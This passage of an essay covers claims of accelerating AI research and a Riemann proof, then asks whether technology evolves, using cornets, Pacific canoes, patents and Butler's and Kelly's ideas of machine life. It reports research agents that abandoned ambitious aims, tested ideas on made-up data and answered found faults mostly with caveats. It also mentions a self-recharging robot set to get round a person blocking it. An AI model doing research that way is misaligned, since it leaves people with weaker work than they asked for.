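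The share of research that Claude leads is also rising fast. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this figure. Zvi cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But AI probably took over the easiest parts first, so the remaining 74 percent may go more slowly. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

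Research without a clear right answer seems to be the hardest part to automate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The graders rejected both of the agents' papers. According to the team's account on the blog AI as Normal Technology, the agents proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after testing them on poor or made-up data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Their own automated reviews found many of the faults human reviewers later raised, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

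Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The test also took place before the autumn, and better models might do better. Still, the test exposes a gap in Wang's argument, which treats difficulty as a single scale with the Riemann hypothesis at the top. Lean can check every step of a proof, but no program can check whether an agent is asking a good question. People also helped choose the approach to the Riemann proof. Alpöge wrote that he picked the two ideas to combine and steered Claude to the right setting, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

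No singularity in the intelligence sense has arrived, but the process that Good expected to cause one has started. The 3-SAT algorithm suggests that the human part of the work could shrink quickly, at least where a computer can check the answer.

### A proof that forecasters put in 2035

The Riemann proof is a better argument for a singularity in the prediction sense. According to Zvi, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s when asked in July, and in about 2035 the week before the announcement. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested "maybe 2050" 35 days before it. When someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within 40 days, it answered 0.05 percent. After the announcement, a betting market's odds that P versus NP, another famous problem, would be solved before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50 percent in about a week. Zvi thinks this was an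 overreaction, but it shows how little confidence people had left in their earlier forecasts.

These were mistakes about the date. People had named an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis years in advance as a sign of very powerful AI, and in December 2024 one man bet that a proof would come by the end of 2026, winning $200. Forecasts of the overall pace have been more accurate. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, compared with METR's estimate of about 2 for progress at Anthropic. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. People seem to have become somewhat worse at predicting individual breakthroughs, but they can still estimate the overall rate to within a factor of about two.

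The proof also falls short of Vinge's stricter standard, a change that no one could explain to us. Alpöge released it as some 17 million lines of Lean code, without an ordinary paper. But Luke Sernau and his collaborators have since cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, and readable explanations have begun to appear, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

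### Growth, work and daily life

World output has not sped up, so a singularity in the growth sense would have to show up in measures of AI itself. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put it at up to 27 hours for public models, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If that doubling time holds, growth is exponential rather than hyperbolic. METR's estimate of the doubling time in early 2025 was seven months, so growth has sped up, but two doubling times are too few to distinguish hyperbolic growth from a jump between two steady exponential rates.

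The tasks behind the 27-hour horizon are self-contained. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to work that a new hire or freelancer could do without knowing the project, very much like Bostrom's recruit on the first day. So the horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do any job for 27 hours.

Freelance work is therefore a fair place to look for wider effects. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real paid projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). This is a very large improvement for one year, but AI still fails on more than half of the projects, even though all of them must be far easier than the Riemann hypothesis.

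So far, AI's effects on employment are much smaller than those of the industrial revolution, though it may be affecting people at the start of their careers. In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but found no clear fall in the total number of workers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

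Research mathematicians have the best claim to have lived through a singularity in the transformation sense. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Alpöge wrote of losing "a principal guiding light", but he also thought the proof might be the start of something greater.

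Kapoor and colleagues argue that so little of this has reached everyone else because people and organisations change slowly, which sets the pace more than the abilities of the machines. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years because of regulations and because untested drugs can harm people. They don't regard such delays as fixed, and want to know how drug testing could become faster. Electricity is a good precedent. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but American factories didn't gain much from electric motors until the 1920s, after their owners had rearranged the buildings and the work around them.

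Arvind Narayanan expects AI to follow a similar course, with its effects spreading "over a period of decades, not months or years", as he told Persuasion in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. The effects may spread faster than that, since a company can start using a new model in a day without rebuilding a factory first. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says his view holds unless something like recursive self-improvement causes a sudden break. Even then, he doubts that any single laboratory achievement would put everyone out of work at once.

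## Does technology change by variation, inheritance and selection?

American factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged buildings laid out for steam. New technology nearly always has to fit in with older technology, and it usually borrows from it too, which is one reason people say technology evolves. One way to test whether this is more than a figure of speech is to apply Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance, and an effect of the variation on the number of offspring.

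The cornet, a brass instrument like a short trumpet, is a convenient test case. The palaeontologist Niles Eldredge, who helped develop the theory that species change in short bursts, collects cornets. He owns about 500, some from as early as 1825, according to Kevin Kelly, whom Collins quotes in *The evolution of cornets*.

### The three conditions, applied to a cornet

Cornets vary. A plain horn can sound only a few widely spaced notes. Pressing a valve sends the air through an extra loop of tube, which lowers the note. In the mid-1820s French makers fitted horns with two valves, which lowered a note by one or two semitones, or by three when pressed together. In the lower part of its range, a plain horn has a gap of six missing notes, and two valves could fill only three of them. By the end of the decade makers had added a third valve, which filled in the rest. They also tried several kinds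 of valve and put the bell (the flared end) on different sides.

Features also pass from one cornet to the next. Makers copied each other's instruments and taught apprentices to build them the same way. Around 1855 Antoine Courtois of Paris moved the bell from the right of the valves to the left, which gave the left hand a better grip. Makers who copied his cornet copied the bell's position too.

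Finally, a cornet's features affect how often makers copy it. A player with three valves could play every note, so the two-valve design had few successors. British players adopted the left-hand bell almost at once, and it eventually became standard in most countries. Quality doesn't explain every choice, though. French and British makers came to prefer valves that slide up and down, while makers in German-speaking countries preferred rotating valves. Good instruments of both kinds play equally well, and nobody knows why the preferences differ. The process can still be called evolution, because chance also affects which variants spread among living things, especially in small populations.

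### Object, design, idea or practice?

So far this has been loose about what counts as a parent and what counts as its offspring. There are at least four candidates:

| Unit | What its offspring would be | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The object | Instruments that makers copied from this one | A factory does not copy its hundredth cornet from its ninety-ninth |
| The design | Later models that makers derived from this one | Makers often take parts from several models at once |
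| The idea | The same idea in someone else's head | Nobody can observe it, and the second person may have worked it out independently |
| The practice | Someone else's way of making or playing a cornet | It can change while the instruments stay the same |

Counting objects can give the opposite result from counting designs. Suppose a factory sells ten thousand cornets of an old model and fifty of a new one, and every rival maker then copies the new one. The old model has done better if one counts objects, but the new one has done better if one counts designs.

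The design is probably the best choice. Historians can often establish which model came from which, and what the maker changed. The information may be in a drawing, a set of tools or a craftsman's memory, and it doesn't have to come in separate units like genes. Richard Dawkins proposed such a unit for culture, the "meme", in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), and critics of cultural evolution have often attacked it as if the whole theory depended on it. Gray, Greenhill and Ross (2007), in *The Pleasures and Perils of Darwinizing Culture (with phylogenies)*, argue that descent with modification doesn't require memes. Darwin's case supports them, because he was right about natural selection even though he knew nothing about genes and had a mistaken theory of heredity.

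### Where new designs come from

The historian George Basalla made the best-known case for descent in *The Evolution of Technology* (1988). He argued that every new artefact is based on an older one, even those that look like strokes of genius. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 had a forerunner in the roller gins that Indian workers had used for centuries. Joseph Henry's early electric motor had a rocking beam, like a steam engine. Barbed wire imitated thorn hedges. Basalla thought people overlook such links partly because they like heroic inventors and partly because inventors who want patents have good reason to play down what came before.

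Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, in *The cultural evolution of technology*, add slower examples. European settlers in North America used an axe with a small, rounded back, which made it hard to swing accurately and useless as a hammer. Blacksmiths there gradually gave it a heavy, flat back, a small change that took at least a century. Ships' rudders took more than five hundred years to develop. Mediterranean ships once steered with enormous paddles on their sides, one of which was 18 metres long and weighed 11 tonnes. The stern rudder that replaced them probably came from the Baltic, where shipbuilders seem to have combined a Norse steering oar with the iron hinges of castle and cathedral doors.

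Basalla's claim is hard to refute, because a historian who looks hard enough can find some ancestor for almost anything. Continuity also doesn't prove selection, since something can change gradually without variants competing, as a person's handwriting does over a lifetime.

The economist W. Brian Arthur thought that gradual change could not explain the most important inventions. No series of small improvements to a piston engine produces a jet engine. In *The Nature of Technology* (2009) he proposed combinatorial evolution, in which people make new technologies by combining existing ones. In his favourite example, radio, engineers in 1912 combined the triode, a kind of vacuum tube, with other parts to make an amplifier. The amplifier made it possible to build an oscillator, which produces a pure wave, and with further parts these led to transmitters, receivers and eventually broadcasting.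 Each new device can become a part in later ones and also creates new needs, as broadcasting created a need for cheap receivers. When something better replaces a device, the parts and trades that served only that device disappear too. Arthur adds that technology is not made from earlier technology alone, because its parts ultimately depend on natural effects, such as the flow of electrons through a vacuum.

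Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak built a computer model to see whether this could work without an inventor. The model, described in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004), started with a single logic circuit, NAND, which has two inputs and gives 0 only if both are 1. At each step, the program wired up to twelve existing circuits together at random and compared the result with a list of needs, such as adding two numbers. If the new circuit came closer to meeting a need than any earlier one, or did the same job with fewer components, the program kept it as a building block.

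Simple circuits lead naturally to complicated ones. A NAND with the same signal going into both inputs acts as a NOT, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. A NAND followed by a NOT gives AND. A handful of such circuits make a "full adder", which adds three binary digits, and a chain of full adders can add numbers of any length.

Within 250,000 steps, or about 20 hours of computing, the basic version had built a circuit that adds two four-digit binary numbers. With a shorter list of needs, the program built an eight-digit adder within 64,000 steps. There are more than 10^177,554 possible functions with as many inputs and outputs as that adder, so it had practically no chance of appearing in a single random jump. The program needed simpler circuits to build on. When Arthur and Polak removed the full adder from the shorter list, the program failed to build even a two-digit adder in a million steps.

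In *An Experiment in Evolution*, Arthur writes that someone who opened the computer at the end might suspect an intelligent designer inside. Two experimenters had in fact written the list of needs, and they chose the shorter list because they thought it would help to build adders. When they replaced the stepping stones with random functions of the same size, the program did worse. The experiment shows that random combination can produce complicated devices if simple useful devices also happen to be parts of complicated useful ones. Radio and radar suggest that this is often true in the real world, but the experimenters assumed it rather than tested it.

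Patents offer a test outside computer simulations. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) studied the American patents granted from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners label whatever is new in an invention with one or more of about 161,000 technology codes. An early patent on recombinant DNA, for example, has 24. Overall, 77 percent of the patents have at least two codes, and the share with only one fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12 percent by 2010. Roughly 60 percent of patents introduce a combination of codes that no earlier patent had, and the rest reuse an old one. This ratio has hardly changed in two centuries, although the number of codes has grown much more slowly since about 1870.

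These figures support Arthur's view of where novelty comes from. They don't measure selection, because a patent shows that someone invented a thing, not that anyone used it. The law also requires every patented invention to be new in some way. The codes reflect how examiners describe inventions, so a different classification system might give a figure other than 60 percent.

The patents also matter for the growth sense of "singularity". If every technology can combine with every other, n technologies form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. 161,000 codes form about 13 billion pairs, and the United States had granted only about 8 million patents by 2010, so inventors were never close to running out of combinations. Youn and colleagues found that the number of new combinations rises in proportion to the number of patents and has fallen further behind the number of possible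 combinations over time. The time and money needed to try combinations probably limited inventors, so combinatorial evolution doesn't lead to hyperbolic growth unless the number of people or machines trying them also grows.

### Does selection leave a trace?

If selection shapes technology, features that matter to survival should change at a different rate from features that don't. Rogers and Ehrlich tested this on the canoes of Polynesia and Fiji in *Natural selection and cultural rates of change* (2008). Boats should be a good case because, as the French philosopher Alain explained in 1908, a badly made boat sinks after a trip or two, so nobody copies it.

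Rogers and Ehrlich took their data from a three-volume survey of Pacific canoes from the 1930s. For eleven island groups, they recorded the presence or absence of 134 features. They classed 96 of these as functional, such as the way builders attached the outrigger (a float at the side that stops the canoe from capsizing), and 38 as symbolic, such as carved figureheads and inlaid shell. For each pair of island groups they calculated

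distance = features found in only one of the two / features found in at least one of them

If one group of islands has features A, B and C and the other has B, C and D, they differ on two of the four features, which gives a distance of 0.5. The settlers came from a common culture, so a larger distance suggests faster change since they separated.

The functional features changed more slowly than the symbolic ones. To test whether this was due to chance, Rogers and Ehrlich shuffled the labels "functional" and "symbolic" among the features 10,000 times, and got a difference at least as large only 56 times. They concluded that selection had probably removed harmful changes to the functional features. Simulations of long voyages suggest that up to half the voyagers may have died, so selection could have been severe.

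The result is interesting but weaker than it looks, because Rogers and Ehrlich were prepared before the test to count a difference in either direction as support for selection. They would have taken slower change as a sign that selection was removing bad designs and faster change as a sign that it was spreading good ones, so only equal rates would have counted against them. They acknowledge that slow change could also come from builders who were careful to keep what worked. The decorations may have changed quickly because islanders wanted to look different from their neighbours.

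Beheim and Bell (2011), in *Inheritance, ecology and the evolution of the canoes of east Oceania*, note that critics had called the result ambiguous. They instead reduced the features to 65 and compared 27 statistical models of which islands had which features. Some models used only the order of settlement and trade between islands, some used only the type of island, and others used both. With all the features taken together, the four best models all used both kinds of information and received 99 percent of the statistical weight, but neither kind explained the decorations well.

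Both ancestry and surroundings shaped canoe design in New Zealand. Polynesian settlers brought outriggers and double hulls, which had steadied canoes made from the narrow trunks of their home islands. New Zealand had much larger trees, and once regular long voyages had stopped, both designs died out there. The Māori dropped the old words for parts of the outrigger or gave them new meanings.

The canoes therefore provide good evidence of inheritance and of adaptation to local conditions, but not of how the adaptation came about. Designs could have improved because crews in worse boats drowned, because buyers chose better boats, or because builders worked out improvements. Only the first would be natural selection in the full sense, in which people with better boats survive to pass on their designs. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* describes such selection as entirely plausible for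 the Pacific voyages, which seems about right.

### Borrowing between lineages

Animals inherit nearly all their genes from their parents, so biologists can usually draw their history as a branching tree. A tree fits the history of musical instruments less well because makers copy from anyone. The blog post *Cornets* (2013) recounts how Eldredge drew a family tree of 36 cornets using 17 features. A new feature in a tidy tree appears once and stays within one branch, but in Eldredge's tree new features kept appearing on many branches at almost the same time because rival makers had copied them.

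In 2007 Eldredge and the biologist Ilya Tëmkin replaced the tree with a network of 39 cornets, in which lines also run between branches. They used one program to build two kinds of tree and another to find likely cross-connections. They added these connections to one of the trees and kept only those supported by at least one feature in the other. *Cornets* expresses doubt that anyone else could repeat this procedure. The individual connections are therefore uncertain, but historians know from other evidence that makers copied each other. Some cornet history is less tangled, and in *Paleontology and Cornets* Eldredge describes how long-bell cornets developed from short-bell ones much as one animal species develops from another.

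Borrowing doesn't stop a process from being Darwinian. Bacteria evolve even though they pass genes to unrelated bacteria, which is one way antibiotic resistance spreads. Lewontin's conditions don't require lineages to form a tree. Gray and colleagues recommend building networks where a tree won't fit and checking them against other historical evidence.

However, borrowing makes it harder to learn from the pattern, because two instruments that share a feature may have a common ancestor or one maker may have copied the other. It also makes instruments harder to name. One with the pitch of a cornet and the slide of a trombone has been called both, depending on who was playing it and in what kind of band. The canoes have the same problem, since neither their structure nor their decoration fits a family tree, according to *Cultural transmission, networks, and clusters among Austronesian-speaking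 peoples*.

### Do inventors see where they are going?

The most common objection to the comparison is that mutations don't occur because an animal needs them, whereas inventors know what they want. François Périnet, for example, set out to make a better valve for brass instruments in the 1830s and succeeded.

Lewontin's conditions can accommodate this, since they say nothing about where variation comes from. Darwin himself began *On the Origin of Species* with pigeon breeders, who know exactly what they want. But foresight does reduce what selection has to explain. If makers could always design the best possible cornet at the first attempt, there would be no bad designs to weed out. An equation published by George Price in 1970 helps to separate the two:

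Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄

Here z is some feature of a design, w is the number of copies that makers derive from the design, and Δz is the average change in z from the original to its copies. A bar and E both mean an average over all the designs. The first term, which uses the covariance of w and z, measures selection, and it is positive if makers copy designs with a high z more often. The second term measures change introduced during copying.

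Suppose that shops offer 100 models of cornet, 20 of them with the bell on the left. Makers derive three new models from each left-hand one and one from each right-hand one, which gives 60 new models with a left-hand bell and 80 with a right-hand bell. The left-hand share has risen from 20 to 43 percent by selection alone. If makers also move the bell to the left in 20 of those 80 models, the share becomes 57 percent, and the extra 14 percentage points come from redesign. In animals, the change that corresponds to redesign is usually small, because mutations mostly occur regardless of what would be useful. In technology it may be large, depending on how much designers understand.

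In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment on this question. French students, working in 14 chains of five people, tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving four weights along its spokes. Each person had five attempts and could see the previous person's last two wheels and their speeds. By the end of the chain, the typical time had fallen from about 29 seconds to about 25, and the best possible was about 23. But when the students judged which of two wheels would be faster, the fifth person in a chain did no better than the first. Both got about four and a half answers out of ten right, while guessing would have given just over three.

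In another 14 chains, people could write down a theory for their successor. This did not make the wheels faster. Most of the theories covered only one of the two things that affect a wheel's speed (how close the weights are to the centre, and whether they are balanced) or neither. People who received a theory tended to explore only the wheels it suggested.

François Osiurak, a psychologist who thinks that technology depends on reasoning, suspected a flaw in the test. One of the three possible answers was always "no difference", and it was always wrong. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, he suggests that students may have expected it to be right about a third of the time. His team built a copy of the wheel and wrote longer tests without that answer. This time, understanding improved along with speed. In *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological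 culture through convergent transformations*, Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues (2022) gave people only partial or degraded information about earlier wheels, and understanding improved again. They argue that people reconstruct a good design by reasoning about it instead of copying it blindly.

Osiurak's criticism of the test is reasonable, but rising scores don't prove that understanding made the wheels faster. Someone late in a chain sees better wheels than someone early on, and may learn from them. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Olivier Morin, a researcher who was not involved, told Scientific American in *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that imperfect understanding is still understanding, and that the students had avoided obviously bad wheels. People seem to search in roughly the right direction without quite knowing why it is right.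 The patents suggest something similar, since 40 percent of them reuse an old combination of technologies, which would hardly ever happen if inventors combined technologies at random.

*The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature* describes a different test that Boyd proposed. If intelligence alone produced good designs, people would keep their ancestors' solutions only when those were still the best, so history would influence designs only briefly. In practice, its influence often lasts much longer. The order in which people settled the Pacific still helps to predict which features their canoes have, and the two kinds of valve have lasted since the nineteenth century.

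Boyd and colleagues also point to John Franklin's Arctic expedition, which was trapped in the ice near King William Island in the 1840s. Its men were as intelligent as the Inuit who had lived there for centuries, but in two winters they could not work out how to make the right harpoons, clothes and snow houses, and they all died. The comparison is a little unfair, because the expedition had to feed more than a hundred men while the Inuit lived in small groups, but foresight clearly wasn't enough for the men to invent what they needed.

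Foresight probably matters much more for some technologies than for others. Nobody could calculate the physics of the traditional bow when people developed it, so its makers relied heavily on copying whatever worked. The engineers who designed the first jet engines could calculate much more. They still had to build and test prototypes, which is also selection, but they did much of the selection on paper before anyone bought an engine.

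### Improving, reviving and making copies

Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who wrote about evolution half a century before Darwin, thought that animals pass on improvements they acquire during their lives. Animals mostly don't, but technology seems to. If a player bends part of a cornet to make it more comfortable and the maker likes the change, the next model can include it.

Whether this is Lamarckian depends on whether the instrument or its design is the unit that evolves. A dent is an acquired feature of one instrument, and no maker copies it. If the design evolves, the comfortable bend is a change to the design itself, more like a deliberate mutation. In either case, Lewontin's conditions require offspring to resemble their parents but allow them to inherit acquired features.

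Such inheritance does affect the speed of change. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* calls it "guided variation" and gives it as one reason to expect culture to change faster than bodies. The archaeologist Charles Perreault compared 573 cases of change in artefacts such as pots, arrowheads and houses with changes in fossil bones and teeth. According to Boyd and colleagues, the artefacts changed about 50 times as fast per generation, after adjusting for the time over which each change took place. Guided variation may not account for all of this difference, since people can also learn from others of any age, while genes are passed on only through reproduction.

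Abandoned designs can also come back. During the nineteenth century, trumpets with valves largely replaced the valveless kind that Bach had written for. In the twentieth, makers began copying museum instruments so that musicians could play Bach as he might have heard it. Kelly emphasizes this kind of revival in the passage Collins quotes, arguing that nature cannot keep an innovation for later use, whereas people can move one freely between products or across time. He is nearly right, but a living lineage can also skip a long interval. In 2005 scientists in Israel grew a date palm from a seed about 2,000 years old. That seed had to survive intact, whereas a maker can revive a trumpet from a drawing. Extinction is therefore less final for technology, and an abandoned design may matter again when conditions change.

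The last difference is that cornets don't reproduce themselves, but this is less of a problem for the comparison with biology than it first appears. A virus can't copy itself without a cell, and the bananas in most supermarkets have no seeds and depend on growers to plant offshoots. Both evolve, so reproduction with outside help can be enough for a Darwinian population. Cornets' dependence on makers does mean that much of what determines a design's success lies outside the design, in the maker's skill, the price of brass and the taste of bandmasters. This dependence also matters for whether machines could be evolutionary individuals, which is a stricter requirement than forming a Darwinian population.

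### What does the comparison explain?

The philosopher Tim Lewens doubts that calling the process selection adds much. In *Cultural Evolution* (2015) he distinguishes three kinds of cultural evolutionary theory. A historical theory holds only that later things descend from earlier ones. A selectionist theory holds that cultural items compete as organisms do. A kinetic theory explains large-scale change by adding up many small acts of learning and copying. Lewens is more sympathetic to the kinetic kind. He worries that talk of selection can merely relabel a familiar story. If "the three-valve cornet was fitter" means only that more makers copied it, it doesn't explain why they did.

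Biologists have had to deal with the same problem. Boyd and colleagues describe a gene that causes severe vision problems and has spread to about 30 percent of the people on the Pacific island of Pingelap. The gene spread not because it helped anyone survive, but because a chief's family that happened to carry it came through the aftermath of a typhoon in the 1700s thanks to its rank. To call something an adaptation, one therefore needs a reason it works that doesn't depend on its having spread. Such a reason can often be found for a technology. The third valve filled the gap in the scale, as anyone can check by counting semitones. No such reason is known for the rotating valve.

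Lewens's criticism is fair to a lot of loose writing about evolving machines, but Lewontin's conditions are literally true of many designs, including the cornet's. In computing, the match can be even closer. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that keeps a collection of computer programs, uses a language model to propose changes to them, tests the results automatically and builds on the ones that score best. Google reported that one of the resulting programs, which assigns jobs to machines in its data centres, recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. The language model has learned from a great deal of human code, so its changes are far from random, but the process still involves variation, inheritance and selection.

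The comparison is most useful where historians have trouble identifying who was responsible for a technology. A historian can explain Courtois's left-hand bell by studying Courtois, his customers and his rivals, and evolutionary theory adds little to that. But no one designed the whole of the traditional bow or the Inuit harpoon, and the people who improved them understood only part of what they were doing. Selective copying explains how such tools could still become so good. Arthur and Polak's stepping stones may likewise explain why inventions often arrive in clusters after one key part becomes available, regardless of who is working at the time.

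All of this concerns designs, which people copy, change and drop. A population of designs can be Darwinian even if no machine built from those designs has ever reproduced.

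## Is technology a new kingdom or stage of life?

The design of a cornet can evolve even though cornets are not alive. Some writers go further and argue that machines, or all of technology, are part of life, either as a new kingdom beside plants and animals or as the stage that comes after them. Samuel Butler, who may not have been serious, was one of the first to argue this at length.

### Butler's mechanical kingdom

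Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, printed in the Christchurch *Press* on 13 June 1863, announced that an "entirely new kingdom" had appeared. Butler had recently read *On the Origin of Species*. He wrote that plants had developed from minerals and animals from plants, and that machines were now developing too, all of them from the lever. (Biologists no longer think that animals came from plants.) In his account, people's use of machines played the role of natural selection. He also thought that machines had useless leftover organs, as animals do. His example was the little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which had once been a broad foot that kept the hot bowl off the table.

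Butler concluded that people were making their own successors, because engineers kept giving machines more power to regulate themselves. He expected machines to look after us about as well as we look after horses and dogs, since they would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. Yet he ended by calling for "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine. He added that if readers thought this impossible, that proved they were already slaves. But being unable to give something up does not make people its slaves, since they could not give up wheat either.

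One objection is that machines have no offspring. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of ideas about self-reproducing machines, recounts that the American botanist Asa Gray compared the history of boats with that of species in 1860, but only on the supposition that "boats could engender". In "The Book of the Machines", three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler argued that machines can reproduce with human help. He observed that red clover cannot reproduce unless a bumblebee carries its pollen, yet nobody says that it has no reproductive system, and he thought people did for machines what the bee does for clover. Nor, he argued, does any machine have to copy itself, as long as some machines make others, just as most of the ants in a colony never breed. In the novel, the people of Erewhon take the warning about machines seriously and destroy everything invented in the previous 271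 years.

Butler was right that red clover needs bumblebees to reproduce. Farmers in New Zealand had to keep importing its seed until English bumblebees arrived there in 1885. But once a bee has pollinated it, the clover grows the seed itself, using instructions in its own cells. A steam engine contributes nothing to the next steam engine, because workers build it with other tools from plans kept in an office. A few machines come closer to reproducing themselves. In 2008 a 3D printer in Bath called Darwin printed the plastic parts for a copy of itself, but people supplied the motors, rods and electronics and put the copy together.

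It is unclear how seriously Butler took this theory. In *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, a letter to Darwin, he called it "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it "for mere fun". He wanted to show how easily a clever writer can defend nonsense, and his target was *The Analogy of Religion*, an eighteenth-century defence of Christianity by the theologian Joseph Butler. A month later, in the preface that NZETC's *Erewhon* reprints, he hinted at the same book as an example of the "specious misuse of analogy". But he may have played down the theory in his letter because he admired Darwin and feared he had offended him. He also kept returning to the subject for nine years, and in 1865 he argued nearly the opposite, that machines are extra limbs, so a person with a plough and a ship is a new kind of person. His argument seems partly satirical, but his warning about analogies applies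 to everyone who has made it since.

### Kelly's seventh kingdom

In the 1920s the French priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and the philosopher Édouard Le Roy proposed that a layer of thought, the noosphere, had formed around the Earth on top of the layer of life. The Russian geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky later used the word for the living world as reshaped by human thought and work. Both versions centre on minds. Kelly (2014), in *Technium Unbound*, said he was instead describing a planet-sized system of machines with people attached to it.

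Kelly calls this system the technium. He begins his case for treating it as one thing by pointing out how much technologies depend on each other. It takes a saw to make a hammer and a hammer to make a saw. His favourite example is Thomas Thwaites, a designer who tried to make a toaster from scratch, starting with ore. Kelly says it cost about $2,000, compared with $30 in a shop, and worked for thirty seconds. He concludes that the web of technologies is a superorganism, like a beehive, which can keep its temperature steady although a single bee cannot.

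The Technium's *The Seventh Kingdom* adds this superorganism to the six kingdoms into which many biologists have sorted living things: archaea, bacteria, protists, fungi, plants and animals. Kelly begins with termite mounds, which biologists call extended phenotypes because genes shape them much as they shape bodies. Nobody inherits the plan of a locomotive, so Kelly calls technology "the phenotype of mind". He finds that both life and technology become more complex, varied, specialised, interdependent and energy-efficient over time, and that both get better at evolving.

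Kelly (2007), in *The Technium and the 7th Kingdom of Life*, admits one large difference, which is that technologies almost never go extinct. About five thousand Americans still make flint arrowheads, perhaps a million a year. (Butler had expected watches to drive out clocks, as if clocks were early reptiles.)

These similarities don't justify calling technology a kingdom. Biologists now group living things by descent, so a group that branched off from the animals would still count as animals, just as birds are still dinosaurs. A hammer inherits no cells or genes. The shared trends don't help much either. Kelly traces the same build-up of order back through planets and stars to galaxies, so it can't be what makes something a kingdom of life.

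Kelly also listed turning points in the history of technology in The Technium's *Major Transitions in Technology*. He modelled his list on a list of major evolutionary transitions by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry.

| From | To | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Primate communication | Language | People could pass on what they had learned without waiting for genes to change |
| Oral lore | Writing and mathematical notation | People could store ideas accurately, index them and examine how they fitted together |
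| Scripts | Printing | Reading became common, and catalogues and dictionaries multiplied |
| Scholarly knowledge | Science | Researchers could test facts and link them to other tested facts |
| Social production | Industrial production | Tested knowledge reorganised work and materials, as in interchangeable parts and the assembly line |
| Material culture | Universal communication | Chips in ordinary objects exchange information |

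The steam engine is missing from Kelly's list because he ranks changes in how people organise information, not inventions. The industrial revolution is one of six turning points, and he thinks none affected the world more than language. Like Hanson's growth figures, the list therefore suggests that a bigger break came long before the nineteenth century.

### Does technology want anything?

Kelly claims that the technium wants things. The Technium's *What Technology Wants* lists more than a dozen wants, including diversity, complexity, efficiency and beauty, and describes them as "not deliberations, but rather tendencies". In a talk to the Carnegie Council, published as *What Technology Wants* (Kelly and Myers, 2010), he said that the technium wants "in the way that a plant wants light", leaning towards it without knowing anything.

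The historian David Nye reviewed Kelly's book *What Technology Wants* in *American Scientist* (2011). He wrote that nearly all historians of technology would reply that technology "has no wants or desires", since a tool does nothing until somebody decides to use it. He called the technium "a woolly concept" that covers almost everything and so defines nothing. Kelly's list of wants seemed arbitrary to him, and he thought one could argue just as plausibly that technology wants to get rid of people.

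Kelly answers that he never meant conscious desires. He uses "want" to mean only that any large system full of feedback will drift in some directions more than others, whatever its makers intend. So he and Nye agree that the technium has no feelings about its future, and the remaining question is whether "want" is a fair word for this drift.

It is more or less accurate to say that a plant "wants" light, because the word is shorthand for a mechanism that selection built. When light falls on one side of a shoot, a hormone collects on the shaded side, the cells there grow longer, and the shoot bends towards the light. Plants have this mechanism because ancestors that bent got more light and left more seeds. Kelly also mentions the owner of a big machine who says that it "wants" to stall. No one selected machines for stalling, so the word is only a manner of speaking in that case. The technium's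 drift is like the machine's stalling unless something has selected among techniums.

Nye's reply is too simple for some individual machines, though. Kelly once stood between a wall socket and a robot that could recharge itself, and reports that it was clearly going to find a way round him. Its programmers gave it the goal of recharging, but nobody had to decide each of its moves. AI agents now pursue tasks this way for hours or days. Such a robot wants something in a much more definite sense than the technium does, so it isn't evidence about the technium.

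### Tegmark's three stages

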